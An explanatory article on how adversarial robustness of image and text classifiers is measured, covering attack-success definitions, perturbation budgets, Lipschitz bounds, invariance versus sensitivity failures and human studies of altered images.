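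- Edit distance counts the characters or words that must change to turn one text into the other. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character but could be the difference between a safe dose and a dangerous one. "Take 5 mg" and "The dose is five milligrams" differ much more and mean the same.
- Embedding distance tries to compare meanings, but a network computes it, and DreamSim shows that such a distance can itself be fooled.
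- A divergence between probability distributions compares how likely the model thinks each possible answer or next word is. It detects changes that do not show in the final text, but the evaluator needs access to the probabilities.

The same choice arises for the input. In the film-review example from *Adversarial Gain*, the output change was about 4.9 times the input change, but that ratio is useful only for comparison with other ratios measured on the same two scales.

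Language models often choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An evaluator should run each prompt several times to measure that variation before testing reworded prompts. If answers differ in 12 per cent of runs with the same prompt and 15 per cent of runs with a reworded one, the rewording accounts for about three percentage points.

### Lipschitz constants of transformers

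A Lipschitz constant could in principle limit how much a language model's output changes for a given change in its input, but most language models are transformers, and their self-attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. To compute the weights, the layer scores how well each pair of vectors matches by taking a dot product, then applies a softmax to the scores.

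For example, suppose a self-attention layer receives three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, a and −a, and uses these values directly. The first token matches all three equally well, so its output is their average, 0. If the first token changes from 0 to 0.01, the weights shift towards a. The output then moves by 0.01 if a is 1, by 0.67 if a is 10, and by 57.5 if a is 100. The slope at 0 is (1 + 2a²)/3, which grows without limit as a grows, so no single constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change for all inputs.

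If the inputs have a maximum size, a finite constant does exist. Real text comes from a fixed vocabulary, and transformers usually rescale the vectors to a standard size before each attention layer. But the rescaling can itself magnify small differences. It adds a small number, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and can then stretch differences between nearly uniform vectors by up to 1/√0.00001, or about 316 times. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but in a model with 24 such steps, those steps alone would contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰, making the bound too large to be useful.

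DreamSim's embeddings come from transformers, so Ghazanfari and colleagues could not use them for a guarantee. They instead trained a different kind of network, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, to imitate the embeddings, which partly explains LipSim's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Even a small constant for a language model would directly limit only changes in the scores for the next token, not changes in the text. Choosing a token from those scores is a classification, so if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the scores can change which one is chosen. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single swap can lead to a completely different answer.

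## When is it right to assume that nearby inputs should get nearby outputs?

A large change in a model's output is a fault only if the right answer stayed the same. The nearness assumption is that the right answer does stay the same when the change to the input is within a small budget. Researchers build this assumption into their measures to different degrees because they disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

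### Three definitions of a successful attack

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the classifier's new answer. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives an input x, c(x) the correct label, and x′ an altered copy of x within the perturbation budget.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | The evaluator must know |
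|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | only the model's answers |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | the correct label of the original |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the correct label of the altered copy |

DeepFool's minimum distortion and certified radii use prediction change. The usual formulas for attack success rate and robust accuracy use the corrupted-instance definition.

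In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) uses two other common names for these kinds of robustness. The "ball" around x is the set of all inputs within the budget. A classifier has *constant-in-the-ball* robustness at x if it gives every input in the ball the label c(x), which rules out corrupted-instance attacks. It has *exact-in-the-ball* robustness if it gives each input in the ball its own correct label, which rules out error-region attacks.

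### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10. The correct label is "low" below 5.0 and "high" from 5.0 up, but a classifier has learned to switch at 5.4. An attacker can move each input by up to 0.3.

- **Input 4.8.** The classifier correctly answers "low". The attacker can't reach 5.4, so the answer never changes, and the attack fails under prediction change and corrupted instance. But at 5.05 the correct label is "high" and the classifier still answers "low", so the attack succeeds under error region.
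- **Input 5.05.** The classifier wrongly answers "low", here and everywhere within the attacker's reach. The attack succeeds under corrupted instance and error region, even with no change at all, but fails under prediction change.
- **Input 5.5.** The classifier correctly answers "high". At 5.3 it answers "low", which is wrong. The attack succeeds under all three definitions.

The next table gives the success rate over all inputs for this classifier and two others.

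| Classifier | Prediction change (%) | Corrupted instance (%) | Error region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 5.4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Switches at 5.0 (perfect) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Always answers "low" | 0 | 50 | 53 |

The perfect classifier has an attack success rate of 6 per cent under two of the definitions, because an attacker can move an input from 5.1 to 4.9 and the label correctly changes from "high" to "low". *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) prefers the exact-in-the-ball definition for this reason. A classifier that always answers "low" gets a perfect score under the prediction-change definition, so *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects that definition.

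In a more extreme case from Gourdeau, the task is to say whether a random string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so under the corrupted-instance definition an attacker who can flip one bit always succeeds against a perfect classifier. A classifier that always answers "odd" does better, because the attacker succeeds only on the half of the strings where that answer was already wrong.

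Measuring prediction change can also miss nearby errors. Suppose each input is a row of switches set at random, and the correct answer is "yes" if two particular switches are on. A classifier answers "yes" only if those two and 18 others are all on. By a formula that Diochnos and colleagues prove, an attacker must flip about ten switches on average to change the classifier's answer. But turning on the two switches that matter takes only one flip on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but the classifier almost certainly still answers "no".

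### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions. *Initial correctness* means that the classifier labels the original inputs correctly. *Truth proximity* means that the correct label stays the same for every change within the budget, which is the nearness assumption applied to labels. If truth proximity holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, and if initial correctness also holds, all three definitions agree. On the line, both conditions would hold if no inputs fell between 4.7 and 5.4. Attacks on the classifier that switches at 5.4 would then succeed on exactly the inputs from 5.4 to 5.7 under all three definitions.

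*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) states that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. Evaluators rely on this agreement because they rarely have labels for altered images. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) calls the corrupted-instance definition more convenient for the same reason. Salvatore and colleagues also define robust accuracy by the original label alone.

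Evaluating an attack that tries only ten altered copies of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would require 100,000 new labels under the error-region definition. It would require no new labels under the corrupted-instance definition, which uses the 10,000 that came with the test set.

Judging the altered copy by its own correct label, as the error-region definition does, would not make robustness easy to achieve. Diochnos and colleagues studied this definition on random strings of bits. If a classifier gets 1 per cent of 10,000-bit strings wrong, an attacker can raise its error rate to 50 per cent by changing about 117 bits per string, whatever the classifier or task. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved similar results for many other kinds of data, but left open whether those results apply to photographs.

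### How far apart are differently labelled images?

The best evidence for the nearness assumption comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training and test image in four collections, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The collections include MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes). Distances are in the L-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

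| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The distance between images with different labels needs to be more than twice the budget. Otherwise the balls around a cat and a dog could overlap, and a classifier would have to give an image in the overlap both labels. All four collections meet this condition. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, more than six times the budget. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a smallest distance of only three times the budget.

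There were a few exceptions. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate picture with conflicting labels. No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture if their labels differ. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

Yang and colleagues also proved what such a separation makes possible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Then there is a classifier that labels every image correctly and keeps that label under any change smaller than r. The proof constructs it:

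1. For each class, compute the distance from x to the nearest image of that class and divide it by r. This is the class's score, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score.
2. Moving x by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
3. A picture of a cat has a "cat" score of 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2.
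4. A change smaller than r raises the "cat" score by less than 1 and lowers the others by less than 1. "Cat" still has the lowest score.

With r = 0.106, a change of 0.031 moves each score by at most 0.29, so "cat" still wins by at least 1.4.

Earlier work proved that accuracy and robustness must conflict on one artificial dataset. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that dataset overlap, and that the proof needs a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the class averages. They conclude that the conflict seen in real networks comes from how people train them.

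Their experiments give this some support. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method that encourages a small local Lipschitz constant, had 91 per cent robust accuracy on its training images but only 49 per cent on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the test figure to 52 per cent. These figures come from ten rounds of PGD, so true robust accuracy may be lower.

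The theorem does not provide a usable classifier, because the scores depend on every image that belongs to each class, including pictures nobody has taken. A training set contains only some of these images, so a new picture of a cat might be closer to a picture of a dog in the set than to any of the pictures of cats.

### Why separation is not enough

A gap between collected images does not show where the correct label changes inside the gap. Suppose someone samples four inputs from the line: 2 and 4, which are low, and 6.5 and 9, which are high. The closest pair with different labels, 4 and 6.5, are 2.5 apart, so r is 1.25. The theorem's classifier switches halfway between them, at 5.25. At a budget of 1.2, no attack changes its answer on any of the four inputs, so it has perfect constant-in-the-ball robustness on them. But an attacker can stay within that budget and move 4 to 5.2, where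 the correct label is "high" and the classifier still answers "low".

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole classes, while they measured only samples. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That argument is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make images that no camera would produce.

The handwritten digits show that pixel distance may be a poor measure of difference in meaning. MNIST has the largest distances of the four collections, yet Gourdeau uses it as an example of classes that may not be well separated, because a three can easily become an eight and some digits could be a one or a seven. The L-infinity distance is large partly because the ink is nearly white and the background is black. If one digit has a stroke where another has none, some pixel differs by almost 1, even if both are threes.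 An image halfway between the closest pair of different digits would be only 0.37 from each, and someone would have to look at it to tell which digit it shows.

The size of a change may not determine whether the label should stay the same either. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a picture of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. After added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, the picture still showed a rose hip. The fourth change turned it into a picture of another class. A budget large enough to include the blur would also include the fourth change, and a classifier that labelled all four pictures "rose hip" would be wrong about the last one.

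It is therefore safest to assume that nearby inputs should get nearby outputs when the perturbation budget is far smaller than any change that could alter an input's meaning, and when the distance metric reflects what matters for the task. The measurements make this assumption plausible for small budgets on photographs of clearly different things, but they don't establish it for every altered image.

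### Treating similar people similarly

In research on fairness, the same condition is a moral rule. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a classifier should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

Here M(x) is the list of outcome probabilities for person x, D is a distance between two such lists, and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The inequality is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a "yes". If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of approval, the other must have between 60 and 80 per cent.

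A bank that approves everyone above a fixed credit score would usually break the rule that nearby inputs should get nearby outputs. Two applicants on either side of the cutoff may be almost identical, but one is certain to be approved and the other is certain to be rejected. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow partly random decisions, so that the chance of approval can change gradually. An image classifier's output also jumps at its decision boundary, so it can satisfy the rule only for images far enough from that boundary.

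Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, just as no attack can change the answer of a program that always outputs "cat". Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier that meets the condition.

Whoever chooses the distance d decides which differences in treatment count as fair. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts but live in different neighbourhoods. If d leaves out the neighbourhood, they are 0 apart and the bank must give them equal chances. If d includes it and puts them 0.4 apart, the condition allows the bank to give one a 70 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent.

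Dwork and colleagues call obtaining such a distance one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Later work has not removed the difficulty. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people similar in one context may not be similar in another, and that defining the distance is hard for those who set the policy. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that a suitable distance may need human judgement and may not be a simple function of the data a classifier receives. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also asks what it means for two people to be similar.

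*Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies the condition to language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. Each input is a question paired with one possible answer, and similar inputs should get similar scores. But two possible answers may differ by a single word, such as "left" or "right", and only one of them is correct. The condition would help only if the chosen distance put those two answers far apart.

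Robustness researchers also choose a distance, but they use the same pixel norms for every task. Dwork's group would ask them to justify that distance for the particular decision.

### A different radius for each input

Some researchers would keep the ball around each input but let its radius vary from one input to another. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four points, two on the left and two on the right. In each pair, the upper point has one label and the lower point has the other.

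| Point | Height | Distance to the nearest point with another label | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, lower | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Left, upper | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right, lower | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Right, upper | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

No classifier can protect both left-hand points at a budget above 0.1. At a budget of 0.1, a flat boundary at height 1 gets a perfect score, even though it passes needlessly close to the lower right point. A boundary that rises towards the right would be better, but it would get the same score at that budget. A budget that is too large can do more harm. Chowdhury and Urner prove that for some data, raising the budget slightly too far makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

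Their *adaptive robust loss* counts an error if the classifier is wrong at x, or if its label changes anywhere in the largest ball around x on which the best possible classifier's label is constant. Nobody knows the best possible classifier for real data, so in practice they propose a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, as in the last column. This keeps balls with different labels from overlapping. With this radius, the flat boundary fails at the lower right point. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also replaces the preset radius with regions that adapt to the data around each point.

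Muthukumar and colleagues vary the limit by direction as well. They define the threat of a change as how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes, divided by how far the image could move in that direction before its label changed. Suppose a picture has two pixels, the only training image of another class lies in the direction of a brighter first pixel, and the label changes once that pixel rises by 0.5. Raising the first pixel by 0.3 and the second by 0.4 has a threat of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Raising only the second pixel by 0.5 has a threat of zero, although both changes have an L2 size of 0.5.

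Both methods fit the data better than one budget for every image, but they estimate the safe region from collected examples. On the line, the samples at 4 and 6.5 would each get a radius of up to 1.25, which is too large for the input at 4. The results also depend on which examples the evaluator has, so two papers' figures are comparable only if they use the same examples.

### Letting the right answer change

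Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change what the model has to match. Let p be the correct probabilities of the labels and q the model's. The two errors below use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

usual robust error = the largest KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) within the budget

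SCORE = the largest KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′)) within the budget

The usual robust error compares the model's answer on the altered image with the correct probabilities for the original. SCORE (self-consistent robust error) uses the correct probabilities for the altered image instead. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 90 per cent for a photograph and 70 per cent for a blurrier copy. A model that gives these figures has a SCORE of zero on this pair, but a usual robust error of 0.12. Training on the usual robust error therefore pushes the model to be too confident about the blurry copy.

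Nobody knows p(x′) for real images, so Pang and colleagues looked for something they could compute. They proved that if a true distance replaces the KL divergence, then

|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

where C is the average, over images, of the furthest that the correct probabilities themselves move within the budget. Lowering the usual error helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit. In a small artificial example, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise at about that point.

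For real networks, Pang and colleagues trained with squared error instead of KL divergence. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this raised one network's clean accuracy from 85.97 to 88.61 per cent and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73 to 61.04 per cent. In a larger network, clean accuracy rose from 86.94 to 89.01 per cent, while robust accuracy fell from 63.58 to 63.35 per cent. The benefit was mostly in clean accuracy. These results support the theory only indirectly, because the inequality applies directly to plain distances, which did not work well in training. They acknowledge that some conflict between accuracy and robustness remains, and suggest that a shortage of training data may cause it.

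They still measure robust accuracy against the original label, because they assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget, even though the correct probabilities may shift. For the blurry cat image, "cat" is still the most likely label at 70 per cent.

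## What goes wrong when a small change alters the right answer?

If an attacker's change alters the right answer, the classifier's answer should change too. Keeping the old answer is an *invariance failure*. The opposite error, a *sensitivity failure*, is changing the answer when the right answer has stayed the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to only 20 pixels. A classifier that still answers "3" commits an invariance failure.

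Attack success rate and minimum distortion count only sensitivity failures, because evaluators compare the new answer with the original one. For an image that the classifier first got right, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Classifier keeps its answer | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer unchanged | Correct, counted as robust | Sensitivity failure, counted as a successful attack |
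| Right answer changed | Invariance failure, counted as robust | Possibly correct, counted as a successful attack |

In the bottom row, the usual scoring rewards the failure and penalises the correct answer. Minimum distortion has the same flaw, because a classifier that keeps answering "3" long after the digit has become a 5 gets a larger distance and so looks more robust.

A test for one kind of failure can miss the other completely. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, using 500-dimensional points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier predicts which sphere a point is on by measuring its distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. It is still almost always right on ordinary test points.

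An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the coordinates the classifier ignores until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is an invariance failure. The attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its distance from the centre comes from the ignored coordinates. The right answer is still "outer", but the classifier eventually labels the point "inner", which is a sensitivity failure. Invariance attacks work only on the inner sphere and sensitivity attacks only on the outer one, so an evaluator who ran only sensitivity attacks on inner points would report a success rate of zero.

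### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a fixed perturbation budget cannot rule out both kinds of failure. For an image x, they define

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ has a different oracle label

One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size hardly affects how the photograph looks. Suppose that no smaller change alters the right answer.

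- If the budget is below 19, the noisy photograph is outside it. A classifier can meet the robustness target and still mistake the noisy goldfinch for something else, so sensitivity failures remain.
- If the budget is above 19, the pineapple is inside it. A classifier that meets the target must call the pineapple a goldfinch, which is an invariance failure.

L2 distance does not match the oracle. For a distance to match, every image with the same right answer as x must be closer to x than any image with a different right answer. A classifier that always gave the oracle label would avoid both kinds of failure. The argument is only that robustness within a fixed distance cannot guarantee that a classifier avoids both.

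A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that matches the oracle perfectly is as hard as solving the classification task. For handwritten digits, the proof works as follows:

1. Suppose someone has a distance that matches the oracle. Take one example of each of the ten digits.
2. Given a new picture, find the closest of the ten examples and use its label.
3. If the picture shows a 3, the example of a 3 must be closer than the other nine. The label is therefore always right, and the distance has solved the task.
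4. In the other direction, a perfect classifier provides a matching distance, which is 0 for two pictures with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

The result concerns distances that match people's judgement perfectly. It does not rule out a distance that matches it better than L2 does, or one that matches it only at short range, which may be enough when the budget is small.

### People and models on altered digits

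To see how often label changes happen within the budgets that researchers use, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models could withstand large changes. For L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, the automated method was:

1. Take a test digit and collect training digits that show certain other numbers. For a 1, these were 4s and 7s.
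2. Rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, and stretch or resize them. These steps should not alter which number a digit shows. Keep the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move every pixel of the test digit towards the corresponding pixel of that version, as far as the budget allows.

A similar method for the L0 norm changed about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels on average when it succeeded. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. The automated method uses no classifier, so the same images can test any model.

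Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted the right answer as changed if at least 70 per cent of raters agreed on a new label.

| Images | Right answer changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 |
| L0, automated | 55 |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21 |
| L-infinity 0.3, handmade | 26 |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37 |
| L-infinity 0.4, handmade | 88 |

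The difference between 37 and 88 per cent shows that the automated method missed many possible label changes, much as a weak attack misses adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.4, a classifier that agreed with the raters would change its answer on at least 88 per cent of the handmade images, so the usual formula would give it a robust accuracy of at most 12 per cent on them.

The researchers also compared several models with the raters, using only images whose right answer had changed. These are the results for a budget of 0.3:

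| Model | Robust accuracy by original label (%) | Agreement with people where the right answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0 | 33 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 92 | 0 |

In the last column, the two models that look robust never gave the new answer. That column is based on only about 21 images, but the results at 0.4 are similar. At that budget, the undefended network agreed with people on 51 per cent of the changed images and Binary-ABS on 8 per cent, although Binary-ABS has a reported robust accuracy of 60 per cent. The undefended network also missed many of the label changes, so training for robustness made an existing weakness worse.

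Binary-ABS rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, and Jacobsen and colleagues explain why this kind of rounding causes both results. Most pixels in these pictures are already close to black or white, so a change of less than 0.5 usually disappears in the rounding. But rounding also erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, which a person can easily see. A picture that people read as a 4 can therefore be identical to a picture of a 1 after rounding.

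The extra invariance also extends beyond the training budget. A network trained to withstand changes of 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more that altered the correct label. But protection against sensitivity failures largely stopped at the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 had 92 per cent robust accuracy at 0.3 and only 7 per cent at 0.4.

### A certificate for the old label

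Invariance failures can affect certified models too. A proof guarantees that one network from 2019 gives at least 87 per cent of MNIST test images their correct original label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 images they had generated automatically within that limit, including those whose right answer had not changed. Its answers matched the original labels for 96 per cent of the images but the raters' labels for 63 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 60 per cent.) On the 50 handmade images, the network agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

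The proof is correct, and the network rarely changed its answer. But the handmade images show that the 87 per cent figure does not mean the network is right on that share of images under every attack within the budget. A larger certified radius would not help, since it would guarantee the old answer for even more images that people now read differently.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem because a dataset can contain clues that are both reliable and hard to disturb, but have little to do with the right answer. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it. Tramèr and colleagues analyse a simplified case that uses two main numbers:

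- The first number is −0.5 or +0.5, and its sign is the right answer.
- The second is −1 or +1, and in the collected data its sign agrees with the first number's sign 99 per cent of the time.

A classifier that uses only the second number is 99 per cent accurate, and an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 cannot alter its answer. But changing the first number by just over 0.5 reverses the right answer, and the classifier's output stays the same. Its robust accuracy is 99 per cent at a budget of 0.99, almost twice the change needed to alter the right answer.

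### How well do norms track what people see?

The digit experiments used budgets about ten times the 8/255 typically used for CIFAR-10. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested digits and small photographs with 399 people. Each person saw unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered to fool people as well. The two kinds of altered images had similar distortion. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

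| Images and size of change | Unaltered (%) | Altered to fool a network (%) | Altered to fool people too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0, 4 to 5 per cent of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

Two changes of the same size can thus have very different effects on what people see, and a change that is large in L2 distance may have little effect. Slightly rotating and shifting a small picture of an animal can produce an L2 distance of more than 15, about two-thirds of the distance between two random images, although people still see the same animal.

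These results do not show that a limit of 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times that limit, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 change that limit allows. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits.

### Invalid images at the standard budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide evidence about the standard budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the network that tops RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, and examined the 2,629 test images it got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each altered image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one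 of the three people did so with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, or about 280 images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had turned these images into pictures of something else, and the benchmark counted the network's reasonable answer as an error. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

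| | All 10,000 images (%) | Without the 727 invalid images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network's robust accuracy | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46 | 96.46 |

The human figures assume that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. On the other 2,629, the three team members averaged about 64 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues separately predicted, from training many networks of different sizes, that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited computing power. They take the agreement between this prediction and overall human accuracy as a sign that a perfect score on the benchmark is impossible.

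The estimate is rough. The raters were few and belonged to the team. They misread more than a tenth of the unaltered copies, so the attack did not cause all of their confusion. The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 pictures before any attack. The study covered only the network's errors. If an altered picture of a horse looked like a deer and the network still answered "horse", the image was among the 7,371 that nobody checked. The study can therefore correct for attacks wrongly counted as successes, but it cannot find invariance failures.

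Invalid images may become more common as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 made a defended model mistake a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. When Fort showed the two images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people made the same mistakes. This is only an anecdote about two images, but it is consistent with the 280 or so deceptive images in the larger study.

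Fort's main finding is that an earlier attack, reported to reduce the same kind of defence to near-zero robust accuracy, started each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes therefore built up to as much as 160/255. An evaluator can catch this error by measuring the distance between the final image and the original.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks draw the line between classes where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two answers, ten per picture. Each of the four networks agreed with people 49 to 51 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because each person's choice matched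 exactly one of the two networks. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others.

A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. This shows that a network's robustness near ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of how it classifies images farther away. It does not show invariance failures within a budget, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

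### When one word reverses the answer

A tiny edit to a text, such as adding "not" to "This medicine is safe for children", can reverse the right answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) contrasts image classifiers, which are too sensitive to small changes, with reading models, which are too stable because they miss small edits that change a sentence's meaning. Researchers also call this excessive stability *undersensitivity*.

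*Contrast sets* test for this directly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test questions slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. In a debate about school uniforms, changing "worn" to "banned" turns an argument against the proposal into one in favour. The experts made these edits without looking for any particular model's mistakes.

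Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten collections of language tasks. For many of the collections, about a week of one person's work produced around 1,000 examples. Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25 per cent. The researchers also measured *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. This is a demanding measure, because a model with an independent 80 per cent chance on each item gets all of a four-item set right only 41 per cent (0.8⁴) of the time. Like a failed attack, a good score is only weak evidence of robustness, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

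Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured both kinds of failure as success rates. In one task, a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The synonym attack replaces words with similar ones and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. The results for the language model BERT were:

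| Training | Accuracy (%) | Synonym attack success (%) | Antonym attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial training | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced training | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

SAFER, the method that protected best against synonym attacks, made the model more vulnerable to antonym attacks. Protecting against one doesn't always weaken protection against the other, since standard adversarial training cut the success rate of synonym attacks by 15 points without raising the rate for antonym attacks. Balanced training teaches the model to treat a sentence as close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. It gave the lowest success rate for antonym attacks but protected less well than SAFER against synonym attacks.

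These figures depend on automatic edits, which sometimes fail to change the right answer when they are supposed to. If someone writes that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" does not alter the conclusion that they want to go out. A model that keeps its answer is therefore right, but the antonym attack still counts as a success.

### Can evaluators avoid the problem?

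A smaller perturbation budget makes label changes rarer, so each recorded success is more likely to be a real error. But it excludes more of the harmless changes that a classifier should withstand, such as slight rotations. Sharif and colleagues warn that lower limits may also stop attacks from finding real adversarial examples. A small training budget does not prevent the side effects either. Even digit classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on images whose right answer had changed.

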